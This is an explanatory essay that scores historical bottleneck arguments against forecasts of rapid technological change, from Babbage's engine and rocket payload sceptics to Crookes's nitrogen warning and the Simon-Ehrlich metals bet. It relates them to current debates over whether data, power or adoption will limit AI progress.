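# The track record of bottleneck arguments against forecasts of rapid technological change

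## What a bottleneck argument claims and how to score one

A bottleneck argument is the claim that a forecast will fail or come true late because of one named factor. The factor may be a raw material, a source of energy, a skill or a stock of data that cannot grow fast enough, or a rule that slows everyone down. People have made such arguments about coal, aircraft, rockets and computer chips, and now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the disagreement over the pace of AI progress is about whether data, electricity, computing power or regulation will hold it back.

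Charles Babbage's calculating engines are an early case from computing. By 1819 Babbage, an English mathematician, had worked out how a machine could do any calculation as a series of small steps, and the British government eventually put £17,000 into building one. Babbage never finished it. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) blamed the precision engineering of the time, which could not produce accurate enough cogs and gears. About a dozen years after Babbage died in 1871, a biographer wrote that the engine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. But in the 1940s engineers built automatic computers using electronics, which needed no fine gears.

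### The argument in steps

Written out, a bottleneck argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The forecast needs a certain amount of factor X by a certain date.
2. X can grow only so fast, and will fall short on that date.
3. Nothing can take the place of X.
4. So the forecast fails.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the forecast calls for *Q* units of output and each unit uses *a* units of X, the forecast requires *a* × *Q* units of X. The sceptic claims that this will exceed *S*, the supply of X at the forecast date. There are four ways to reject the conclusion, and each denies a premise.

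Efficiency makes *a* smaller, so the forecast needs less of X than the sceptic assumed. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) recounts in *The Direction of Technological Change* that British mills found ways to waste less cotton when the American Civil War cut off their supply. New supply raises *S* faster than the sceptic thought possible. In a talk around 1970, Clarke said that critics of the first motor cars saw the lack of roads outside the cities as a fundamental limit, but that Americans built those roads within a lifetime.

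Substitution, which means replacing a scarce input with more of another, contradicts the claim that nothing can take X's place. After Japan occupied Formosa in 1895 and tried to exploit the island's near-monopoly on natural camphor, chemists elsewhere worked out how to make camphor synthetically. A different design can also remove the need for X altogether, when only one way of building the thing required it. Electronic computers are one example. Another is the railway bridge over the Menai Straits in Wales in the 1840s. The Admiralty's demands for headroom and width restricted the bridge's form, so the engineers invented a tubular one.

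There can be more than one way around a single limit. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, worked out in his head that a very long-range rocket must be more than 90 per cent fuel and could carry almost nothing. His arithmetic was right. An atomic bomb weighed five tons, so a rocket to carry one between continents would weigh about 200 tons, against 14 for the German V-2. Soviet engineers built the 200-ton rocket. Clarke writes that the Americans virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost half a decade, until they could make warheads that weighed a fifth as much.

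### Why a shortage attracts effort

Rosenberg thought such escapes were more than luck. Economists of the 1960s held that a competitive firm has no particular reason to look for ways of saving labour rather than materials, since a pound saved on either reduces costs equally. Rosenberg replied that this general incentive to cut costs explains very little about where inventors look. He argued that firms go after "the most restrictive constraint" because they face it every day.

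One of his examples is a steel alloy for cutting tools that Frederick Taylor and colleagues showed in Paris in 1900. It cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22 for heavy cuts. Existing lathes could not take the strain, so the lathe became the bottleneck, and over the next decade its makers redesigned the frame, gearing and controls. Strikes could also prompt invention. When boiler-makers walked out of William Fairbairn's works in Manchester, Fairbairn devised a riveting machine, patented in 1837. By his own account, two men and a boy could use it to fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had by hand in a twelve-hour day.

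The historian of technology Thomas Hughes described the same pattern at the level of the whole system, using the term "reverse salient". In military language, a salient is a bulge in the front line, and a reverse salient is a stretch that has fallen behind and holds up the advance. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the ship's compass. Iron hulls and electric motors filled warships with stray magnetism, which threw off the magnetic compass just as longer-range guns were making small errors in bearing matter more. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on the problem, with funding from an arms race, and by the eve of the First World War several of them had developed a gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect.

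The technology writer Nicholas Carr points out on the blog Rough Type that clearing one reverse salient tends to expose another, often where engineers thought their work was finished. His example is refrigeration. A sceptic can therefore name a real obstacle every year for decades while the system keeps growing. It also means that overcoming the last obstacle doesn't prove that engineers will overcome the next.

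A well-known scarcity attracts money and talent, which weakens the inference from "X is scarce" to "the forecast fails" but does not reverse it. Rosenberg warned that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing", and claimed only that new constraints have sometimes proved beneficial. He also describes a constraint that armourers failed to overcome. In the sixteenth century they kept thickening their plate against firearms, until a suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the middle of the next century infantrymen commonly wore a leather jerkin instead. He treats farming as a different kind of exception, because farmers saw their problems clearly but lacked the training to solve them. Many of those problems had to wait for specialists in genetics and soil chemistry.

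### Ruling out one design

Clarke collected cases in which eminent scientists had declared something impossible. They are useful here because the arithmetic was often correct. In 1926 a Professor Bickerton tried to show that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon. A projectile must reach 7 miles a second to escape the Earth, and at that speed each gram carries 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerin, which Bickerton took to be the most violent explosive available, holds less than 1,500 calories per gram, so he concluded that it could not lift even itself.

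The conclusion fails even if both figures are right. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen yields more energy than the same weight of nitroglycerin. More importantly, the fuel does not have to escape, because a rocket burns most of it close to the ground and sends only the payload on. Thirty-three years later, a Soviet rocket delivered half a ton to the Moon. The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell made a subtler mistake in 1941 when he calculated that a round trip would take a million tons at take-off for every pound of payload. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton with 1962 technology. Campbell's mathematics was "impeccable", but he had assumed an inefficient path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity at low altitude.

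Bickerton and Campbell each ruled out one design and thought they had shown that reaching the Moon was impossible. Clarke called this sort of error a "failure of nerve", because better designs were already in print. He kept the term "failure of imagination" for cases where the vital fact was still unknown. For example, Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of the idea of harnessing its energy, and died in 1937, before uranium fission was discovered. Reading more widely can help a sceptic avoid a failure of nerve but not a failure of imagination, because the missing fact has not been discovered yet.

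Clarke picked these examples because the sceptics were wrong, so they don't show how often sceptics are wrong. He also concluded from them that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough, which is far more than they can support. In the talk of around 1970, he expected ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001.

### The scoring rules

Stories like these are easy to collect and easy to reinterpret, so scoring them requires strict rules. A case counts only if someone named the limiting factor in advance. Babbage's engine therefore does not count, because the biographer foresaw failure but Clarke supplied the cause some eighty years later. The forecast also needs a date. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was impossible "for many years". The Soviet Union tested an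 intercontinental missile in 1957, but his forecast is hard to score because "many years" could mean more or less than twelve.

A case that counts gets one of five verdicts, depending on whether the factor was scarce in the way claimed, whether progress fell behind the forecast, and whether the factor caused the delay.

| Verdict | Was the factor scarce as claimed? | Did the forecast slip? | Did the factor cause the slip? |
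|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Yes | Yes, and it has still not come true | Yes |
| Delayed | Yes | Yes, it came true late (the verdict gives the years) | Yes, mainly |
| Bypassed | Yes | No: substitution, efficiency, new supply or another design kept progress on pace | Does not arise |
| Never bound | No | Perhaps | No |
| Open | The date has not passed, or the evidence does not decide | | |

The question about cause matters most, because a sceptic can correctly predict a delay but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose someone in the 1820s had written that Babbage would fail for want of accurate gears. Babbage did fail, but in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed one of his Difference Engines from the original drawings, keeping to tolerances that Victorian workshops could have met, and it works. (Clarke conflates this machine with the Analytical Engine, a later and far more ambitious design.)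 Cost, a long quarrel with the engineer who made the parts, and the government's withdrawal in 1842 look like better explanations. Although the sceptic would have predicted the failure correctly, the verdict on the bottleneck would still be "never bound". That may seem harsh, but anyone who believed the sceptic would have spent money on better gears, which were probably not the obstacle.

The verdict also depends on whether the forecast is about a component or the service it provides. In the warship example, the limit held if the forecast was that magnetic compasses would go on guiding the fleet, but the gyrocompass bypassed it if the forecast was that the fleet would go on finding its way. Components often reach their limits while the service keeps improving, and lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips with light, raises the same question. The verdict has to apply to the forecast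 that people actually made, which is usually about the service.

Some bottleneck arguments name several factors at once. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They put the chance of running such AI for under $25 an hour at 16 per cent, and of building enough chips and power plants at 46 per cent. Multiplying all ten gives 0.4 per cent. As they admit, any product of ten probabilities will almost certainly be low; even ten steps at 90 per cent each give only 35 per cent.

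They say the method fails if the forecaster overlooks parallel paths to the same result, as Bickerton did, or judges each step by today's conditions. Success at the earlier steps would bring heavy investment in the later ones, much as Rosenberg would predict. They believe they avoided both errors. The forecast date is seventeen years away, so it is too early to judge.

### Both sides of the AI debate cite history

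In *But won’t we run out of data*, an online supplement to their book on the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a shortage of data would slow AI companies only until someone invents methods that need less of it. As evidence that such methods exist, they cite the human brain, which learns from far less data than current AI and belongs to a body that runs on about 100 watts. They add that humanity has a "pretty strong track record of success" when it puts its best minds to something known to be possible, but they concede that AI may yet hit a wall. The brain is good evidence against premise 3, the claim that there is no way around the scarce input, but it doesn't show when researchers might find one, and bottleneck arguments are usually about timing.

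In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from history that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, each with its own limits on speed. One precedent they use is electrification, which took 40 years to show up in productivity because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. They still expect the technology itself to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also ask whether a bottleneck can be eased, for example whether clinical trials could go faster if they will otherwise hold back AI-designed drugs.

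The two camps are largely forecasting different things. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast what it will change and when. Both could be right, as they would have been about electric motors in 1900. Their main disagreement is whether adoption would continue at its old pace after much more capable machines arrived. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) summarizes the view that, although electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, superintelligence would do so very shortly after arriving. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, leaves some room for this view, defending the historical model "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

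Precedents cannot settle that dispute while each side picks its own. Synthetic camphor and the forty-year wait for electrified factories are both real cases, but people remember some cases and forget others, so we cannot tell from these two which kind is more common. To find out, someone has to collect the forecasts first and then look up the outcomes.

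## How often technology forecasts come true: large scored samples

Since the 1970s several researchers have scored technology forecasts, dozens or hundreds at a time. They rarely recorded the objections people raised at the time, so their figures don't directly show how often bottleneck arguments were right, but they do provide a baseline. If most forecasts of rapid change fail or come true late, a sceptic who doubts all of them will usually be right about the date, whatever the stated reason. Bottleneck arguments have to be right more often than that sceptic before their success is much evidence that the factors they named mattered.

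### The samples and their hit rates

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay as they were proved neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change. So doubting any one forecast was probably a good bet, but predicting no change was a worse one, because a forecast can also fail when something else new arrives instead.

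In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers scored near the top, and human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion scored near the bottom. About 45 per cent of the list proved accurate, whereas Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of it.

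Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied a stricter test of dates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as a success only if it missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a significant difference. Their employer, a defence contractor, then enlarged the sample to 1,055 checked forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), short forecasts again did better than long ones, and extrapolating a numerical trend did better than asking for opinions.

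Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30 per cent rule to forecasts of ten years or more, taken from documents published between 1964 and 2000. Some were about population, energy or the economy, and 128 were about technology. The success rate varied little with the length of the forecast: it was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. Mullins estimated that random guessing would have had a success rate of 21 per cent.

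Kott and Perconti (2018) reported much higher scores in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 to 1. A statement scored 1 if any developed country had tested a finished system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally.

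Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used a commercial test instead, asking which of the "breakthrough technologies" picked by *MIT Technology Review* had reached $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. A pilot study, *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, used a lenient test, accepting 20-year forecasts about two diseases if they were close to correct or merely pointed in the right direction.

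| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or in process | Under 50% |
| Albright's panel, in Muehlhauser | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average grade of "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 years or more | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
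| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system exists somewhere | 76% (average grade) |
| Funk | 40 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |
| *Development of a Group Judgment Process* | 17 | Close or directionally correct | 88% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in how the forecasts were scored. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as wrong if the event came too early or too late, while Kott and Perconti counted anything that existed by 2020 as correct. Requiring that one army has tested a weapon is also a much lower standard than requiring that a product has $10 billion in sales. Who does the scoring can matter just as much. The futurist Ray Kurzweil scored 78 per cent of his own predictions as correct, whereas an outside grader, in *Futurist predictions*, gave him 7 per cent, though the two may not have graded the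 same predictions.

Scoring a vaguely worded forecast depends heavily on the scorer's judgment. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for the foundation that commissioned the 2018 study, quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The wording doesn't specify how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Mullins found a prediction from the same year that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, a description that already fit the bazooka, which dates from 1942.

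Forecasts about information and communications technology scored higher than forecasts in other fields under more than one marking scheme. In the military sample, forecasts about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright's panel found about 80 per cent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications correct, and less than half in the other fields. Albright's explanation was that computing already had steady trends in cost and performance by 1967, which a forecaster could extend. Mullins's results fit this, since forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those that relied on expert opinion only 16 per cent. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, so the gap may reflect that report more than expert opinion in general. Still, a sceptic is probably less likely to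 be right when disputing a long-running trend than when disputing a panel's guess about a new machine.

### Late, early or never

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts. Errors in dates can be measured only for events that have happened, so these findings do not rule out the idea that forecasts of rapid change usually come true late. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 152 came true inside the permitted window, 84 came true outside it, and 187 had no recorded date of coming true. If half of the 84 were early and half late, then 229 of the 423, or 54 per cent, came true late or never.

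Of 58 expert forecasts, 39 had not come true. The other 19 came true six years sooner than the experts expected, on average. That average can be misleading because it leaves out the 39 and so makes experts look too cautious.

The 54 per cent figure is rough. It includes forecasts about population and economic growth, and Open Philanthropy objects that the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which often produces odd verdicts. The foundation advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Even so, the calculation shows how large a problem there is in scoring sceptics. If ten people each blame a different bottleneck for the same failed forecast, all ten are right that it would miss its date, but under the scoring rules, only those who named the real cause get credit.

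The baseline also depends on how bold the forecasts are. Open Philanthropy notes that a forecaster can score well just by making easy predictions, and that most of these studies have no convincing way to tell easy predictions from hard ones. Sceptics presumably attack the bold forecasts, which fail more often than average. Someone who attacks only those could be right 70 or 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything about materials or energy. Forecasts of growth markets may be an example. The business writer Steven Schnaars, in a book reviewed in *Back to the future again*, estimated that fewer than a quarter of predicted growth markets ever appear.

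None of this shows that a technology will never arrive. A ten-year forecast that comes true after fourteen years still counts as a failure under the 30 per cent rule. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly suggests that futurists have been fairly good at judging what is feasible but have often set their dates too early, while educated opinion in general has badly underestimated what is feasible. This is one person's impression from reading many old predictions, not a count. If it is right, sceptics have been better at judging when technologies would arrive than whether they were possible.

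### How long inventions waited

In 2026 the writer Brian Potter looked at successful inventions to find what had held them back. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to examine whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that most could not have, and that useful technologies tended to appear quite soon after they became possible.

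The post uses the aeroplane as its example. Powered flight needed an engine that produced a lot of power for its weight, and no such engine existed until about 1880. The earliest feasible date was therefore the late 1880s, roughly fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The argument that engines were too heavy was right in 1870 but wrong by 1900, even though no aeroplane had yet flown and the argument would have looked as strong as ever. So the lack of a working machine is poor evidence that an old bottleneck still exists.

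Potter's result suggests that missing components are often real obstacles, as sceptics argue, but also that inventors move quickly once the component exists, which counts against assuming a long delay afterwards. Hindsight may bias the result, because a historian or an AI model can find a recent precursor for almost any invention and call it essential. But closer study has tended to support it. The writer Jason Crawford keeps a list of inventions that seem to have come later than they could have, such as the wheel and the bicycle, and Marginal Revolution notes that some ideas of this kind turned out to need precursors after all.

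More seriously for this report, a study of inventions includes only things that somebody eventually invented, so every obstacle in it was overcome. It can show how long those obstacles lasted, but not how many others were never overcome.

### The cases that go missing

This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by some cases being remembered or recorded while others are not. It is worst in collections of anecdotes, where, as Open Philanthropy observes, each side lists the forecasts that suit it. The effect is probably more lopsided for doubts about technology. If a famous scientist says that a machine cannot work and it then works, people repeat the story long afterwards, but there is usually no story to repeat if the doubter was right.

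Suppose sceptics make 100 bottleneck arguments, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. Suppose people remember half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the right ones.

| | All cases | Share remembered | Cases remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic right | 40 | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Sceptic wrong | 60 | 1 in 2 | 30 |

Someone who collects every remembered case finds 34, and the sceptic was right in 4 of them. The apparent success rate is 12 per cent, but the true rate is 40 per cent. If people instead remembered half of the correct doubts and a tenth of the mistaken ones, the collector would find 20 correct and 6 mistaken, an apparent success rate of 77 per cent.

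If *r* is the chance that a correct doubt is remembered and *w* the chance that a mistaken one is, the odds that a remembered doubt was correct are the true odds multiplied by *r*/*w*. Here *r*/*w* is one fifth, so true odds of 40 to 60 become 8 to 60. Collecting more cases doesn't remove this bias, because *r*/*w* stays the same. Nor can we assume that careful personal records avoid it, such as the tally that the chip-industry analyst Dan Hutcheson kept on Moore's law, unless we know how the cases got onto the list.

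Scored samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. Mullins judged 761 forecasts clear enough to check but could check only 435, of which 152 succeeded. The success rate for the full set could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if every unchecked forecast failed, to 63 per cent, if every one succeeded. The extremes are unlikely, but forecasts about abandoned technologies may well be harder to check than forecasts about familiar ones.

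Kott and Perconti removed conditions from the forecasts before scoring them. If a forecaster had written that a technology would be available if some line of research made enough progress, they scored only the claim that it would be available. This made the forecasts easier to grade, but it discarded the part where a forecaster would have named the limiting factor. Their list also includes both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. One is that an electromagnetic gun will operate on an aircraft by 2020, and another is that no such guns will be available on ground or air platforms. The average score of 0.76 covers both kinds, so it is not purely a measure of how often optimists were right.

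They also scored only forecasts, which left out technologies that appeared without one. They say this may be a far more profound limitation than any in the grading. Funk did count such technologies, and found that four of the magazine's 40 picks passed $10 billion in sales, but so did eight technologies it had not picked. The sample contained no forecasts of those eight for a sceptic to attack, so even a complete record of forecasts and objections would miss much of the rapid change that took place.

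## Materials: what a century of prices shows

Memory and missing records distort collections of forecasts. Commodity prices are less affected, because traders and governments recorded them every year, whether or not anyone had predicted a shortage. If a material is running out, its price should rise, so a long price series can be used to test past claims of shortage, though the result depends heavily on how the test is set up.

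### Crookes and the nitrogen shortage

The British chemist William Crookes warned of a coming wheat shortage in his *Address of the President before the British Association*, given at Bristol in September 1898. The world's bread-eaters had increased from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million, and the wheat supply had kept up because farmers continued to plough new land. Crookes surveyed the wheat-growing countries and concluded that they could add about 100 million acres to the existing 163 million. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that would feed the growing population until 1931.

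After that, farmers would have to get more wheat from each acre, which would take nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can absorb it only in "fixed" form, in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate. The one large source was the natural sodium nitrate in a strip of desert in northern Chile. Trials at Rothamsted, an English research farm, suggested that about 23 pounds of nitrate produced one extra bushel. Crookes calculated that raising the world's yield to 20 bushels an acre would take 12 million tons a year, ten times what Chile was exporting. On a generous estimate, the Chilean beds would last fifty years at a million tons a year, but only four at the rate he thought necessary.

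So far this is a standard bottleneck argument, but Crookes thought Chilean nitrate could be replaced. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue," he said. In 1892 he had shown that a strong electric current makes air burn and produces nitric acid. He estimated that with cheap electricity from Niagara, nitrate made this way would cost £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s. for Chilean nitrate.

A different method succeeded, which Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909 by making ammonia from hydrogen and atmospheric nitrogen in the laboratory (TU Freiberg, *Knowledge creates power*). The chemical company BASF assigned Carl Bosch to do it on an industrial scale. The reaction needs high pressure and temperature, and Bosch's test reactors often exploded. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, the first full plant, at Oppau in Germany,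 started up on 9 September 1913 and made 40 tons a day in its first year. That was less than 1 per cent of the nitrogen Crookes had asked for, but more and larger plants could be built.

When 1931 came, the agricultural scientist John Russell looked back at the forecast in another address to the British Association, *The Changing Outlook in Agriculture* (1931). He called Crookes's figures "remarkably accurate" and thought the world would have been starving if science and farming had stood still since 1898. Instead, farmers could not sell what they grew. *The World Wheat Situation, 1930-31* (1931), a review by Stanford's Food Research Institute, reported record stocks and the lowest prices since 1894. The Depression was pulling down most prices, but wheat was unusually cheap even compared with other commodities.

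Most of the extra wheat came from extra land, not higher yields, so the Haber-Bosch process does not explain most of the increase. Outside Russia, farmers got 15 bushels an acre in 1930, about the average for the previous ten years and well short of Crookes's 20. They were growing wheat on more than 200 million acres, and the world total, including Russia, had probably passed the 263 million that Crookes took to be the ceiling. He had called hopes for the Canadian prairies exaggerated. Russell credited plant breeders, whose hardier varieties opened up dry and cold regions, and engineers, whose tractors and combine harvesters let far fewer people work far more land.

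Synthetic nitrogen mattered more later. Industry now makes about 180 million tons of ammonia a year, which contains as much nitrogen as 900 million tons of Chilean nitrate. Crookes had also feared a permanently higher price for wheat, but Ates (2024) reports that the real price has generally fallen over the past century (*Inflation-adjusted price indices for corn, wheat, and soybeans show long-term declines*). The verdict is "bypassed", because natural nitrate could never have supported modern harvests and a new source was available before farmers needed it. Nitrogen was not yet the limit in 1931, however, because the land had not run out.

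### Does a warning that prompts its own solution count as wrong?

In his address, Crookes said that hunger would come unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen, so their success doesn't refute him. The Spectator compared the address to W. S. Jevons's 1865 prediction of a coal famine, and anyone who took it as an unconditional prediction of hunger was misled. Almost nothing can refute a warning of this form, because the forecaster can say that people listened if the shortage never arrives.

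To earn that credit, the forecaster needs evidence that the warning changed what people did. In Crookes's case, that evidence is weak. By his own account, chemists had been trying to fix nitrogen for years, and a fertilizer selling at £7 10s. a ton gave them a reason to continue, much as Rosenberg would expect. According to *The World Wheat Situation*, farmers ploughed new land in the 1920s because of several years of high prices, cheaper machinery and government policy.

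The value of Crookes's warning also depends on how listeners used it. Someone who bought Chilean nitrate beds in 1898, expecting to own a scarce resource in 1931, would have done badly, but someone who paid for research into fixing nitrogen could have done very well. A scorecard of forecasts records that Crookes predicted events poorly, but not that he identified a problem worth working on.

### Five metals, 1980 to 1990

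In 1980, 82 years after Crookes spoke, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a bet to settle a similar argument. Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected a growing population to make resources scarcer and more expensive. Simon expected them to become less scarce and cheaper in the long run. A shortage raises the price, and Simon thought people would respond by using less, looking for new deposits, inventing substitutes and recycling, until the price fell below its level before the shortage.

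Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the dates. In September 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in real terms ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, they would. All five metals became cheaper. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) puts the fall at more than 60 per cent for tin and tungsten and about 20 per cent for copper, while nickel and chromium barely moved. The basket as a whole lost 36 per cent of its real value. Its original $1,000 price was equivalent to nearly $1,600 after ten years of inflation, so in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

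Only some of this fits Simon's theory. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper to a new way of extracting it, which is the kind of response Simon had in mind. Tin fits less well, because an international cartel had been holding its price up until the cartel collapsed in 1985. Simon was also lucky with the closing date, since nickel and chromium would both have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier.

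### Running the bet again

Several economists have since asked who would have won in other decades.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, using prices for the same five metals adjusted for consumer price inflation. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. The actual bet covered one of the fifteen worst periods for him.

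In *Luck or insight?*, Pooley and Tupy (2020) changed two things. They divided each price by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers to measure how long someone had to work to buy the metal. They also left out years when the United States was at war, because the original contract cancelled the bet if the country was at war on the closing date.

*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a trade in which Simon sold Ehrlich's basket short, so that he profited if its price fell, and simulates many possible price histories. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a post on an economics blog, quotes the paper's estimate that Simon would win only 37 per cent of the time. Emmett and Grabowski also argue that Simon should have insisted on as many materials as possible, because a price trend shows up more reliably in a broad basket than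 in five metals, and that Ehrlich could have picked a better mix for the same risk.

| Analysis | Method | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for consumer prices, 99 windows | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Pooley and Tupy, all years | Adjusted for hourly pay, 110 windows | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Adjusted for hourly pay, 73 windows | 30.1% | 69.9% |
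| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated prices | 63% | 37% |

These analyses disagree mainly because of choices their authors made before looking at who won.

The choice of deflator, the series used to remove inflation, can decide whether Ehrlich or Simon wins. If a metal's price rises 10 per cent more than consumer prices over ten years, while wages rise 20 per cent more, Ehrlich wins when the price is adjusted for consumer prices. Adjusting for wages instead makes the metal about 8 per cent cheaper, and Simon wins. The gap between the two measures grows much larger over a century. Pooley and Tupy found that between 1900 and 2019 the basket's price in dollars rose about thirtyfold, but hourly pay rose more than 230-fold, so the working time needed to buy it fell by 87.2 per cent. Working time is a good measure of how affordable metals have become but a weaker measure of scarcity, because wages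 rise whenever workers become more productive at anything, which makes almost any material look more plentiful by comparison.

Leaving out the war years matters about as much. It removed 37 of the 110 windows, and judging by the percentages, Ehrlich had won roughly three-quarters of those. Wars raise metal prices for reasons unrelated to geology, and the contract contained the clause. But Pooley and Tupy counted the War on Terror as a war, and its years overlap with the commodity boom of the 2000s, which Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, attributes to China's industrialization. So the exclusion probably discards some of Ehrlich's best windows for a reason unrelated to why he won them.

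The result can also depend on the dates chosen. The 2009 version of *Luck or Skill?* stopped at 2007 and gave Ehrlich an average gain of 10.5 per cent. Adding 2008, and so one more ten-year window, raised the average to 12.8 per cent, which implies that the basket's price more than tripled between 1998 and 2008. Kirchner followed the metals to 2024 (2019 for tungsten) and found only copper and chromium more expensive in real terms than in 1980. But for a bet made in 1900, Kirchner found Simon clearly ahead for the first 99 years and behind on most of the metals by 2024.

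The 99 windows also overlap, so they provide less evidence than 99 independent ones would. The window from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the one from 1951 to 1961, so a single boom can give Ehrlich several wins in a row. The century contains only about ten separate decades, and with so few, a score of six to four is hard to distinguish from chance. Our World in Data, which scored each metal separately by decade, found a roughly even split.

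Broader baskets still require these choices. Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, found that the real price of 42 commodities, weighted by the value of their production in 1975, rose by 41 per cent between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28 per cent a year. An earlier version with 30 commodities and weights from 2011 showed a rise of 252 per cent, according to *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end* on the trade site Mining.com. That version gives more weight to oil and other goods that were expensive in 2011, which probably explains much of the difference.

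On balance, the long price series supports Simon, but much less strongly than the bet's fame suggests. The strongest evidence is the quantity of metal produced. According to Our World in Data, the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, at real prices that have not changed much. If ore had been running out as Ehrlich feared, that growth should have pushed prices up steeply.

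### What a price rise does and does not prove

None of these analyses examined whether a shortage of metal had held back a technology. Even if Ehrlich had won the bet in every window, that would not have shown that anyone built fewer power lines or jet engines for lack of copper or nickel.

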